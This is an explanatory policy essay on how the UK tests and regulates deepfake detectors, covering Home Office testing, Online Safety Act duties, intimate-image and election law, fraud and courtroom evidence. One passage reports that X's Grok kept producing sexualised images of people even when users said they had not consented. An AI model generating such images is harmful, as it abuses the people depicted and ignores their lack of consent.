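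The prosecution might have to disclose an unpublished error rate to the defence if it weakened the case. But somebody would first have to know the error rate existed, and prosecutors can ask a judge to let them withhold sensitive material. The Post Office scandal is a warning against relying on disclosure. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon, while people who worked on the system knew about faults that the defendants had no way of finding.

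NIST is planning for court use from the start. Its forensic project includes a "Challenge Kit" with sample files, scoring software and a technical document on how to produce test reports "suitable for judicial scrutiny". Examiners learn the method by practising on the sample files, then build a test set for their own agency, so the method can be public while the agency's test files stay private. A small police force may not have the time or skill to build a good test set, so a central body such as the Home Office could build a better one.

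### Publishing the scores but not the files

NIST has shown with face recognition that a test can be public while its test files stay secret. Companies send NIST their software in a standard form, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using millions of photographs that the companies never see. NIST publishes the test plan, the submission rules, and sample images that companies can use to check that their programs will run. It then publishes the error rates under each company's name. It limits how often a company can submit, because a company that could try a new version every day would gradually learn from its scores what was in the hidden set.

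In 2019 NIST published a study of 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers, based on about 18 million photographs. Many of the programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when they were Asian or African American than when they were white, though some of the most accurate programs had much smaller differences. NIST did not need to release the photographs to show buyers which programs these were and give developers with poor results a public reason to improve.

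There is also a British precedent for publishing test results. The National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using, and in 2023 it published error rates, including differences by sex and ethnicity. It did so even though wanted people have a strong reason to evade the technology.

RIVR has published less. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 products for catching people who hold a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera. DHS identified each by a code instead of a name. Twelve were "passive", meaning the user doesn't have to do anything, such as turn their head. Only one of these met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people.

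Paravision, the company behind that product, soon identified itself. So did Idemia Public Security, which had done well among the six products that prompt the user to do something. The other companies had weaker results and so less reason to come forward. A buyer who read the coverage would therefore learn of two companies worth considering, but not which of the remaining products to avoid.

Even results that don't name the products can be a useful warning about a whole market. In another round, DHS tested seven products for spotting forged identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one met the target for security and that none were robust. A bank that relied on such a product would have good reason to recheck it. DHS was more cautious with an earlier document test and didn't release the full results,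 according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*.

| Programme | Method public? | Test files public? | Scores public? | Names public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | Yes | Yes, after the contest | Yes | No, team codes |
| Facebook's contest | Yes | Training clips, but the final set was hidden from entrants | Yes | Yes |
| NIST face recognition | Yes | Samples only | Yes | Yes |
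| RIVR, early rounds | Measures and targets | No | Yes | No, but companies can name themselves |
| UK framework | List of criteria | No | No | No |

The Home Office could copy most of NIST's approach without giving criminals much help. It could publish how many real and fake files it used for each kind of media, how it processed them, which thresholds it chose, and both error rates for every product, with margins of error. It could withhold the files, the names of the generators and the scores for each generator. Police forces and other approved buyers could see those scores in private, and each company could see enough of its own scores to fix its product's worst weaknesses.

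Some companies might refuse to take part if the Home Office planned to name them, particularly small ones that could lose most of their customers after one bad result. The first round could identify companies only by code, as RIVR did, and later rounds could name them. That would give companies a chance to improve before they are named, though police buying a detector before then would need to see the names in confidence.

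Deepfake detection is harder to test this way than face recognition. NIST can use a good collection of photographs for years because human faces don't change much. A collection of deepfakes from early 2026 would lack examples from the newest generators by the end of the year. The Home Office would have to keep replacing its files and retesting products, and an old score left online without a date could mislead buyers.

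But because fakes change fast, test files also need less secrecy as they age. Once the Home Office had replaced a set of files, it could release many of the old ones, as ASVspoof's organisers do after each contest. Criminals would learn little about the current tests, and researchers could check the old labels and scores. The Home Office could never release child abuse images or intimate pictures of real victims. An independent laboratory legally permitted to hold this material could instead repeat the tests and publish only the error rates.

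## Can the government make anyone meet the standards?

Nobody in Britain has to use a deepfake detector that meets a government standard, and the government had not published one by early December 2026. It could create a requirement by having public bodies refuse to buy detectors that score badly, or Ofcom, the communications regulator, could add detection to its rules for online platforms. Purchasing rules would affect only companies that want to sell to the state. Ofcom can impose very large fines, but its rules so far are about finding illegal images, whether or not AI made them.

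### Buying detectors

The government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a law. If the Home Office told every police force to buy only detectors that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of real files, companies would have to meet that figure to sell to the police. The stated plan is weaker. Phillips wrote in February 2026 that the scores would support purchasing decisions and "ensure frontline users have access to the most effective technologies". Nothing published since then obliges a police force to follow the scores, so a force could still buy the cheapest product regardless of how it scored.

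Even advisory scores could matter a lot to sellers. According to Biometric Update, the market report that DSIT published in March 2026 found that the number of companies offering detection had grown by nearly 380% since 2017. Most are small, and most still depend on early-stage investment and struggle to grow. One police contract could make a big difference to a company like that, so it would have good reason to fix any weaknesses the Home Office's tests found.

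Buyers also need help comparing products. Suppose one seller advertises 98% accuracy on clean photographs and another advertises 91% on compressed clips from social media. The second product may well be better, but a police buyer couldn't tell from the adverts. PUBLIC, the firm that researched the report for DSIT, concluded that more standardised accuracy testing would bring some certainty to the market. The Home Office's framework could provide that testing.

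Good test scores won't help if the best product can't compete. American companies lead the market, and a few told PUBLIC that they felt restricted from taking part in UK challenges and public purchasing. They have to join "UK government frameworks", which are lists of approved suppliers, not the framework for testing detectors. The report also mentions difficulties sharing data, because American companies don't work under the GDPR, the European data protection law, which the UK has kept a version of.

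These complaints come from a handful of companies that want the business, and some foreign suppliers did get into the January 2026 event. The police also have good reason to be careful about sending a victim's photographs to a server in another country. But if the Home Office tests only the companies that have already got through the paperwork, the detector that scores highest may not be the best one for sale.

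Purchasing rules give the government little power over social networks, because those companies aren't trying to sell detectors to the police. The government promised "clear expectations for industries" in its February announcement. If those industries include social media, it will need a different law to enforce them.

### What the Online Safety Act asks of platforms

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users can see one another's posts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the main duties on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025. A platform must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal content. It must also take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering content linked to priority offences, which are crimes the Act lists for preventive action, and remove such content swiftly once it knows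 about it. The list includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from the service, or to make internet providers block it in the UK.

The Act treats a deepfake like any other content. Sharing a fake nude without the woman's consent is illegal, and so is using a cloned celebrity voice in an investment scam, but the offence lies in how people used the deepfake. An AI video of a dog playing the piano is lawful. A platform could in principle meet all its duties without identifying which files AI had made.

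PUBLIC reported that safety-technology companies saw "a lack of clarity" about how the Act applies to deepfakes, and that platforms had responded by waiting to see what would happen. DSIT commissioned the research in late 2024, before the duties on illegal content took effect, so some of that confusion may have since cleared up.

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures for meeting the legal duties. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) describes these measures as "not mandatory in themselves". A platform can do something else if it keeps a record and can show that its own method meets the duty. But the law treats a platform that follows all the relevant measures as having complied. That makes the codes much stronger than ordinary advice, because a company's lawyers will usually prefer following a list that guarantees compliance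 to arguing with the regulator.

If Ofcom added a measure to one of its codes calling for a deepfake detector with a minimum score, most large platforms would probably adopt one, but no code seems to contain such a measure.

### What platforms now have to look for

The closest measure in force targets intimate image abuse. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended that certain services use hash matching. The platform computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and compares it with the hashes of images people have already identified as abusive. Even a resized copy will usually match.

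A teacher who finds a fake nude of herself online can use StopNCII.org, a service run by the charity SWGfL, to make a hash of the picture on her own phone. Only the hash leaves her phone, and it goes to participating platforms. If somebody uploads a copy to one of them, the platform can catch it before her pupils see it. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), its decision of 18 May, recommends a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

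Hash matching works equally well on real and fake images because the software doesn't have to tell them apart. The teacher has supplied the fact that she didn't consent, which no detector could find in the pixels. But the method finds only copies of images that have already been hashed. If a classmate makes a new fake every evening, those images won't be in any database, and a woman can't create a hash of a fake she doesn't know exists.

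The matches can also be wrong. Some of the roughly 50 organisations and people who commented on the plan worried about databases of "unverified" hashes, where nobody at the database has checked the picture the code was made from. A politician could, for example, submit the hash of an embarrassing but fully clothed photograph to get it taken down. Ofcom therefore treats a match as a reason for the platform to judge whether the image is illegal, and has drafted guidance on how many matches people should check.

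The measure applies to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, with rules that vary by size and type. It covers some small file-sharing services if their risk is high, and large general search engines whatever their risk. Ofcom seems to be following it up. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports contact with 25 high-risk services by 26 October. Several were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it didn't name.

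Ministers have described the measure as more binding than its legal status suggests. A government statement of 1 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026), called it "a clear legal expectation" that services would use hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools". A platform without hash matching has to prove that something else works as well, although the expectation isn't quite an order.

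The minister for online safety laid a new code before Parliament on 16 November (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). It recommends that certain services use technology to find child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before. Hash matching finds only known images, so platforms will presumably need software trained to recognise abuse in new ones. AI-made images of children will count just as photographs do. The intimate image measure took four months to go from Parliament to enforcement, and at that speed the new code would apply from about March 2027.

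| Measure | What the platform has to find | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Copies of known intimate images | In force since 30 September |
| Removal within 48 hours | Intimate images that somebody has reported | Law changed; Ofcom due to consult on the code by the end of the year |
| Proactive technology | New child sexual abuse images | Laid before Parliament on 16 November |
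| Deepfake detection | Whether AI made or altered a file | No measure |

### How a detection standard could get into the rules

The Act already requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias automatic scanning technology is before recommending it in a code, and the code can refer to an existing technical standard. Ofcom could therefore recommend, for example, that platforms label suspected deepfakes using a detector that had passed the Home Office's tests. This is probably the easiest legal way to make social networks take the framework seriously.

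Ofcom would need to see much more than the government has published, including results on bias, and it would have to explain its recommendation.

The Home Office can't make this happen on its own either. It runs the framework, but Ofcom, which is independent, writes the codes, and another department handles them in government. That department has changed. Ofcom's June amendments went to Parliament with an explanatory memorandum from DSIT, but the November amendments appeared in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). So the officials who know how the detectors scored may not be the ones who decide what platforms should do.

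Ofcom has a stronger power over terrorist and child sexual abuse material. It can order a particular service to find this material using "accredited" technology, which must meet minimum standards of accuracy that ministers approve. In its *Consultation* (2024), Ofcom asked what those standards should be, and it planned to send ministers its advice in spring 2026.

This is the closest British law comes to a compulsory pass mark for detection software. It shows that Parliament is willing to tie a legal order to a measured level of accuracy. But unless Parliament extends the power, Ofcom can't use it against fake nudes of adults, cloned voices or false videos of candidates, which are most of what the February announcement was about.

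### Chatbots and the investigation of X

The Grok scandal showed that the Act did not cover some companies that make deepfake tools. It covers X because X's users see one another's posts. But on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation.

Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that, early in 2026, the Act covered a chatbot only if it let users interact with each other, offered search or produced pornography. If a fraudster had used any other chatbot to fake a photograph of somebody's injured grandson and posted it on a social network, the network would have had duties under the Act, but the chatbot's provider would not.

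Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. In February and March its staff tested X and Grok with accounts that Ofcom controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to focus on whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, but it set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content because X had fixed the problem.

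The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says that Ofcom's October update disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, but it doesn't say when this was tested.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If it finds them, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision or fine. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

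Better detection would have added little here, because Grok was X's own chatbot and X could have known which pictures came from it without analysing them. Ofcom has to decide whether X assessed the risk and took proportionate steps to deal with it.

### What the police have to prove

The criminal law applies to the people who make and share fakes, and it has changed faster than the rules for platforms. Parliament added the main offences on intimate images of adults in England and Wales to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 through three later Acts.

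| Conduct | Sections of the 2003 Act | Added by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image without consent | 66B | Online Safety Act 2023 | In force 31 January 2024 |
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking somebody to create one | 66E and 66F | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a nudification tool | 66I to 66L | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Police guidance published 15 October 2026 |

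Three days before the creation offence took effect, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, said in Parallel Parliament that the government would make it a priority offence. Platforms would then have to act in advance against content linked to it, as they already must for the sharing offence. By June, Ofcom was telling services in its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) to update their risk assessments for new priority offences, which probably included this one.

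The sharing offence applies whether or not the picture is real, because the law covers any image that shows, or appears to show, a person in an intimate state. If a man posts a nude picture of his former girlfriend, police have to prove that he shared it, that she didn't consent, and that he didn't reasonably believe she had. Arguing that the picture is AI-made doesn't help him, and a detector's score is irrelevant to all three points.

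The creation offence depends on the image being fake, at least in part, because it covers a picture that looks like a photograph of the victim but isn't simply one. A detector could help if the accused man said she had posed for it. But police would usually have better evidence. The woman can say she never posed, and his phone may hold the holiday photograph he started from, the instruction he typed and a receipt from the app. Police would still have to prove that he made the image and that she hadn't agreed.

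In a case about a nudification tool, the evidence is the software and whatever shows who wrote, advertised and sold it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences. If a tool leaves recognisable traces, a detector might link a fake to it, but that would only support a case against the tool's maker.

Police seem to be getting stuck on problems other than detection. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes several investigations into images made with Grok that stalled because officers couldn't identify the suspects, get information from X or pursue people abroad. Even a perfect detector that showed an image came from Grok wouldn't identify the person behind an anonymous account. The article is a contributor's piece that relies on the outlet's own earlier reporting, and several cases don't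 establish a national pattern.

Detection matters more when a case depends entirely on whether a recording is genuine. Political deepfakes raise the same question in public, often a few days before a vote.

### Political deepfakes

On 30 November 2026 the House of Lords debated the Representation of the People Bill, which covers elections. Several peers called for a ban on AI-made video and audio of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real.

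Mortimer reports that Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, told the House about two fake videos from October 2025. One showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, which she went on to win. The other showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who told him that the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

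Supporters of a ban can point to a gap in the law. A sexual deepfake of an MP is illegal, but a fake of the same MP announcing a defection usually isn't. The MP could sue for defamation, but that is expensive and difficult when the account is anonymous. Mortimer found no sign that anyone had faced prosecution for "malicious communications" over a political deepfake.

The gap is narrower during an election. The Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct made to affect the result. It also forbids knowingly false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, if they are made to help a rival. Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act cover false statements about a candidate's character or conduct. A video like the Connolly one about a British candidate might therefore already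 be illegal. The Freeman video probably fell outside these rules, because no general election was under way and changing party is more a political act than a personal one.

None of this election law depends on how somebody made the false statement. A court wouldn't need a detector to establish that Freeman hadn't defected, since he could say so and his party could confirm it. A ban on passing off invented words as a real politician's could work the same way. The government's objection is much stronger against a ban on anything AI-made, which would also cover obvious satire and an MP's own campaign video with an AI-generated background.

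Even so, ministers have a serious argument about speed. A court can take months to hear witnesses, but a platform might have only an hour before a clip reaches a million voters. Lin and colleagues' results on political videos showed that the available software isn't good enough to decide alone whether a clip is fake. A candidate filmed saying something disgraceful could claim the video was a deepfake, and a cautious platform might take down genuine, important footage until after the vote.

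Mistaking a real picture for a fake does far less harm under the law on intimate images than it would under a ban on political deepfakes. If a woman reports a nude picture of herself and the platform wrongly thinks it is fake, taking it down is still right. But removing a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe would hide evidence of a crime from voters. So the government can consistently ban intimate deepfakes and refuse a general ban on political ones, even if platforms use the same poor detectors for both.

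The refusal is consistent with testing detection tools, since ministers have good reason to test tools they think are unreliable. It is harder to reconcile with the plan to set detection standards for industry. Setting a standard that companies have to meet means accepting that some level of performance is good enough to act on. If "reliable" means that a detector never makes mistakes, no product will ever pass and there is little point in setting expectations.

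The law allows for imperfect measurements elsewhere. The drink-driving limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, but police don't normally prosecute below 40, which leaves a margin for error. A platform could be similarly cautious with a detector by asking a person to check any political video that scored above a strict threshold, and adding a warning instead of deleting it.

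To require even that, ministers would have to say how many real videos a detector may wrongly flag and how many fakes it may miss. The framework is supposed to produce those figures. The government could then use them to tell peers how far the best products fall short of what a law would need, or which are good enough for a warning label.

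## Would better detection reduce the harm?

Better detection helps when somebody doesn't know whether an image is fake and can act on finding out. Child abuse investigators are often in that position. A woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her already knows it is fake, so a more accurate detector does much less for her.

Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the Swiss security company ImmuniWeb, raised the main objection on the day of the February announcement. He told The Register that the plan was unlikely to bring "any systemic improvements in the near future". He said free tools and groups of experts already expose fakes, and after that "the biggest question is what to do next". He expected reputable sites to remove a fake quickly, even without scientific proof, but thought clandestine or anonymous sites would be less cooperative. He called the plan a "solid start" but wanted changes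 to the law worldwide instead of unenforceable codes of conduct.

Kolochenko's point about free tools is weak, because most of them do badly on recent fakes. He may also be too generous to reputable sites. Monaghan (2026), in *Big Tech is failing our democracy*, a commentator's newsletter, describes an AI-made video that falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta left it up, arguing that it broke no rules and didn't need an AI label, until Meta's Oversight Board ordered it to remove the video. The dispute was about Meta's rules, so a better detector would probably not have got the video taken down sooner, which supports Kolochenko's larger point.

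The City of London Police expects more from the project. In the UK government's announcement, Deputy Commissioner Nik Adams said that rigorous testing and clear expectations for industry would "significantly bolster law enforcement's ability to stay ahead of offenders". He gave no figures or examples. Kolochenko, however, was mostly talking about removing fakes from websites, and detectives can use a detector's result without a website's cooperation.

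### Finding real children

The case for giving police better detection is strongest for child abuse images. Officers have to investigate every report in case a child is being abused, whether or not the image turns out to be real. Citing a 2023 assessment by the WeProtect Global Alliance, an international body that works against online child abuse, PA Consulting warned that police couldn't yet pick out fakes automatically, so backlogs would grow and children would wait longer for help.

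The same report shows how long it takes to check images by hand. In one month of 2023, people posted about 20,000 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum. Twelve analysts from the Internet Watch Foundation spent 87.5 hours assessing roughly half of them, or about half a minute per image, and judged about 3,000 to be criminal. At that speed, one person would need 8,750 hours, or about five working years, to check the million images that officers sometimes find on one phone. The analysts were deciding whether each image was illegal, not whether it was real, but either task would take too long for officers to look at every image first.

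Correct results from a detector would let officers start with the images most likely to show a real child. They would still have to return to the others, since some fakes contain a real child's face or body. If a force has enough staff to follow up 50 possible victims a month, a better detector would make it more likely that all 50 are real children, but it wouldn't by itself let the force follow up more.

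Officers could also share their findings. PA Consulting suggested adding fields to the databases that police and charities use to recognise known images, to record how much of an image is fake and which tools were used to make and analyse it. Police would then not search for a child whom investigators in another country had already found to be computer-generated. But a wrong entry could stop several forces from looking for a real victim, so the databases would also need to show how sure the first investigator was.

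When the UK government published its case study of earlier work, it hadn't settled where in an investigation to use a detector. Its technology unit, ACE, had asked three outside organisations (Blueprint, Camera Forensics and TRMG) to help find the stage where detection would "add most value". The next step was to be a trial, but no result seems to be public.

### Fraud has to be caught before the payment

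PA Consulting's report includes three fraud stories, two made up and one based on a real case. They show how much depends on timing.

A scammer clones the voice of Peter's granddaughter, who is in Thailand, and sends him a panicked voice note claiming she has had a moped accident and needs £2,000 for the hospital. Peter, a retired finance chief, pays through the link sent with it. He would never upload the note to a detector, because he has no doubt that it is her. To help him, his phone or messaging app would have to check every voice note automatically.

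That brings back the problem of false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app checks ten million voice notes a day and 100 of them are cloned. A detector that catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of real notes would give 90 correct warnings and about 100,000 wrong ones. Peter would have learned to ignore the warnings long before he received a correct one. The app could check only notes that ask for money and come from an unfamiliar number, but then it could just tell him to ring his granddaughter, without analysing the voice.

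Jackie has sent about £10,000 over a year to David, whom she met online and sees on video every few weeks. Because she sent the money gradually, a deepfake warning on their first call could have saved nearly all of it. But romance fraudsters don't always need a deepfake. If David shows his own face and lies about owning a business, the detector will correctly report that the video is real, and Jackie may trust him more.

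The third story is based on the engineering firm Arup, which lost about £20 million. An employee was suspicious of an invitation to a video call, but seeing deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues reassured him. He then made 15 transfers. This is probably the strongest case for live detection, because the video overcame his doubts and a company can install detection software for all its staff. Even a warning after the fifth transfer could still have stopped the other ten.

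Detection after the payment helps the victim much less. It could help Adams's officers connect cases if several recordings contained traces of the same voice-cloning tool, but thousands of innocent people may use that tool, and the account that received the money is usually a better lead. No published trial seems to compare fraud losses with and without a detector, so any estimate of how much money detection would save is a guess.

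### Intimate images

Seeing the app's name in the corner of the image doesn't comfort a pupil who learns that her classmates have looked at a fake nude of her. She needs the platform to take it down and people to stop making more.

A detector also can't determine whether the people pictured consented. It would flag an AI-generated picture that a couple had agreed to make of themselves, and pass a real photograph that a man had posted of his former girlfriend without asking her. Even if it correctly identified a fake, a platform could label the picture "AI-generated" and leave it up, which would not help the victim.

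Detection helps when people believe the picture is real. A teacher suspended over a fake has good reason to want an expert to confirm that it's fake, and so does someone whose family thinks she posed for it. The framework could help that expert choose a reliable tool. But this help comes after the picture has spread, and it leaves the person in the picture to prove that it's fake.

Andrea Simon, director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, welcomed the government's work but said in the February announcement that "the onus cannot be on victims to detect and report abuse" and then "battle with platforms" over its removal. She said platforms "could and should be doing so much more".

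Duties to find and remove intimate images move some of that work to the platforms, which testing detectors doesn't do by itself. Those duties now exist or are on the way. The government's promised standards for industry could add to them, but for this kind of abuse, a standard for how quickly platforms remove reported images would do more good than one for how accurately they identify AI-generated images.

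### Detector output as evidence

PA Consulting cites an estimate that 90% of criminal cases rely on digital evidence, and describes three points at which police might check whether it is genuine. An officer could run a quick check on first receiving a video, a specialist could look more closely before the decision to charge, and a forensic expert could do a full analysis before trial. Only the forensic expert's analysis would normally produce evidence for a jury.

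The report asks whether a court should treat an image as fake if a tool rates it 85% likely to be a deepfake, and what happens at 65%. Neither number settles anything, because a score isn't the chance that this particular image is fake. A court needs to know how often the detector gives such a result for real images and how often for fakes. It can then combine the result with everything else it has heard:

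new odds that the image is real = old odds × (share of real images that get this result / share of fakes that get it)

Suppose a court has banned a man from going to his former partner's house. She produces a photograph of him outside it, and he says she made it with AI. An expert analyses the photograph with the commercial image tool that did best in Chandra and colleagues' test. That tool missed 29% of fakes, and its other published results imply it wrongly flagged about 1.2% of real images.

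| Chance that the photograph is real, on the other evidence | After a "real" result | After a "fake" result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 77% | 2% |
| 90% | 97% | 13% |

A "real" result makes only a modest difference, because the tool also labels many fakes as real. A court that was undecided before would still have almost a one in four chance of being wrong about the photograph. A "fake" result appears to matter much more, and could turn a strong case for the woman into a hopeless one.

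But the table uses error rates measured on other people's images. If her phone had used AI to sharpen the photograph, the true false positive rate could be far higher, as Nebioglu and colleagues found with real photographs that had only passed through editing software. If a detector flags nearly all real photographs of this kind, a "fake" result is almost no evidence that the picture is fake. An expert would have to find out how she took and stored the picture before interpreting the score.

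When two detectors agree, the second adds less evidence than it seems to, because both could make the same mistake if developers trained them on the same old fakes. When they disagree, each side can hire an expert who prefers the detector that helps its case, but a defendant without money may not be able to hire anyone. PA Consulting therefore wants the defence to have access to similar expertise.

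It also argues that every tool in the justice system should be tested on a common set of files, because otherwise nobody could have "any level of confidence in the tooling". This is a very good argument for the Home Office's framework, provided that courts see the error rates.

Civil courts may need deepfake detection tools more than criminal courts do. PA Consulting describes a 2019 custody dispute in which a mother, following instructions from online forums, used deepfake audio to make the father seem aggressive. A district judge told the firm that civil courts don't examine evidence as closely as criminal courts do and might be easier to fool. Few parents in a custody case can pay for a forensic expert, and a cheap detector with unknown error rates could make things worse.

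Police can avoid some of these arguments about recordings they make themselves. A body camera can compute a digital fingerprint of its footage straight away, so anyone can check later whether the file has changed. This wouldn't help with the woman's photograph.

### The Electoral Commission's pilot

The Electoral Commission's pilot comes closest to the popular idea of a system that searches for deepfakes. It ran before the votes of 7 May 2026 in England, Scotland and Wales, and looked for AI-made audio and video meant to mislead voters, such as a false clip of a candidate pulling out (Eichler, 2026, *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*). Ball reported that the AI flagged 147 of about three million posts, and staff referred ten of those to platforms or the police.

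Ten of the 147 posts that staff read, or about 7%, led to action. That percentage doesn't measure how often the AI was right, because some of the other 137 posts may have been AI-made but harmless, like a cartoon of a party leader as a pigeon.

To estimate how many misleading posts the AI missed, staff would have to check a large random sample of the posts it hadn't flagged. If they had read 1,000 and found nothing misleading, there could still have been as many as 9,000 misleading posts among the three million. To be 95% confident that there were fewer than 100, they would have had to read about 90,000 without finding a misleading one. It would take less work to add a few hundred known fakes to a private copy of the posts and count how many the AI caught, but this would only measure how well it found fakes of those kinds.

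Surveys of voters can't fill the gap. Lepper (2026) reports in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* that 30% had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May elections. Monaghan reports that one in ten people in England had seen a deepfake. The first survey's question was broader, which may explain much of the difference. In either case, one popular clip could account for thousands of answers, and many people can't recognise a fake.

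The Commission set its three-hour target for warning candidates because its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, thinks a post takes roughly that long to go viral. Catherine Connolly, for example, knew without any software that she was still standing for president of Ireland, but she needed to hear about the fake video as early as possible so that she could deny it.

A detector for this job can therefore be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate. It only has to pick out suspicious posts, since staff check them and the candidate usually knows what she said. But a candidate has a strong reason to call a genuine recording fake if it is damaging, so staff would then need evidence from someone else, such as another person who was in the room.

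For the Commission, Kolochenko's question about what to do after detecting a deepfake is harder than detection itself. Sarah Mackie, the Commission's head in Scotland, said before the pilot that officials would contact the police and the candidate and inform the public, according to *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*, a summary of a Guardian article. She admitted that the software couldn't always give complete certainty. The Commission can currently only ask for material to be removed, and she said it wanted "takedown powers", which would let it demand removal.

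The police may not be able to do much either. *Political deepfakes*, a briefing by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, points out that the 1983 offence of making false statements about a candidate doesn't explicitly mention synthetic video or cloned voices. Both the Commission and a parliamentary conference on candidates' safety want Parliament to update the offence. Rangarajan accepts that finding a culprit usually takes weeks or months, so the Commission concentrates on warning the people affected and leaves the search until later.

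Still, an early warning can reduce harm even if the fake stays online. A candidate who hears about a fake at noon can put out a denial in time for the evening news. The pilot didn't test how well this works, since Rangarajan said the ten posts hadn't had "a giant effect". He would prefer another body to take over large-scale monitoring, saying "I think others could do it better".

Voters who use chatbots to check whether media is AI-made may get poor advice. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

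### The National Centre for Information Defence

The government has since promised a new body that might take on some of this monitoring. In *PM speech at UNGA*, given on 22 September, Prime Minister Burnham (2026) told the UN General Assembly that he was asking security chiefs to start work on a National Centre for Information Defence. It would "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), a group of MPs that had recommended such a centre in March, welcomed the news.

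Little else about the planned centre is settled. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, is leading the early work and that the centre's powers are unclear. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told Martin she hoped for an agency accountable to Parliament instead of "one more unit". Joe Devanny of King's College London thought the plan could mean anything from renaming existing work to a serious change of approach. On 12 October, the Prime Minister repeated the commitment in *PM statement to the House of Commons* (Burnham, 2026) but gave no budget, opening date or powers.

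Nothing published seems to connect the centre with the deepfake framework, and most of the tactics that Burnham listed don't depend on deepfakes. He accused Russian agencies of using bots, fake websites and falsified newspaper articles, and of copying the branding of 28 British organisations. A deepfake detector can't identify a fake website that uses the BBC's logo. It would also have had little to detect in an Iranian operation that Ahmed describes, which used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write nearly 100 false news stories.

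France's agency for foreign disinformation, Viginum, avoids judging whether individual claims are true. Its deputy head told Martin's publication in 2025 that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. The British centre could do the same and use detectors as one clue among several. If twenty new accounts post the same cloned voice within a minute, the pattern suggests coordination even when the detector's result is inconclusive. But Williams-Dunning noted that Viginum has no explicit mandate to disrupt operations, whereas Burnham wants his centre to disrupt them. A false alarm matters more if it can lead to action against somebody's account.

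The centre could also face accusations of censorship. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, compares the centre to a US Department of Homeland Security effort that "miserably failed" in 2022. Responsibility is still moving between departments. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* notes that Burnham decided in his first week to abolish DSIT, one of the departments behind the framework, and make DCMS the lead on information resilience.

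### When real recordings come under suspicion

More checking also means more mistakes about genuine recordings. A wrong "fake" result could lead a newspaper to drop a true story, or a police officer to doubt a victim. Better detectors make fewer of these mistakes, but Young and colleagues warned that people are more inclined to believe the ones that remain.

The other risk is that somebody caught on a genuine recording calls it a deepfake. PA Consulting expects both prosecution and defence to use this tactic more often. In a rape case, a defendant who challenged messages or videos on the victim's phone could prolong the phone's examination, delaying the trial and causing the victim more distress. Lawyers might respond by submitting hundreds of similar photographs instead of a few, and somebody would have to review them all.

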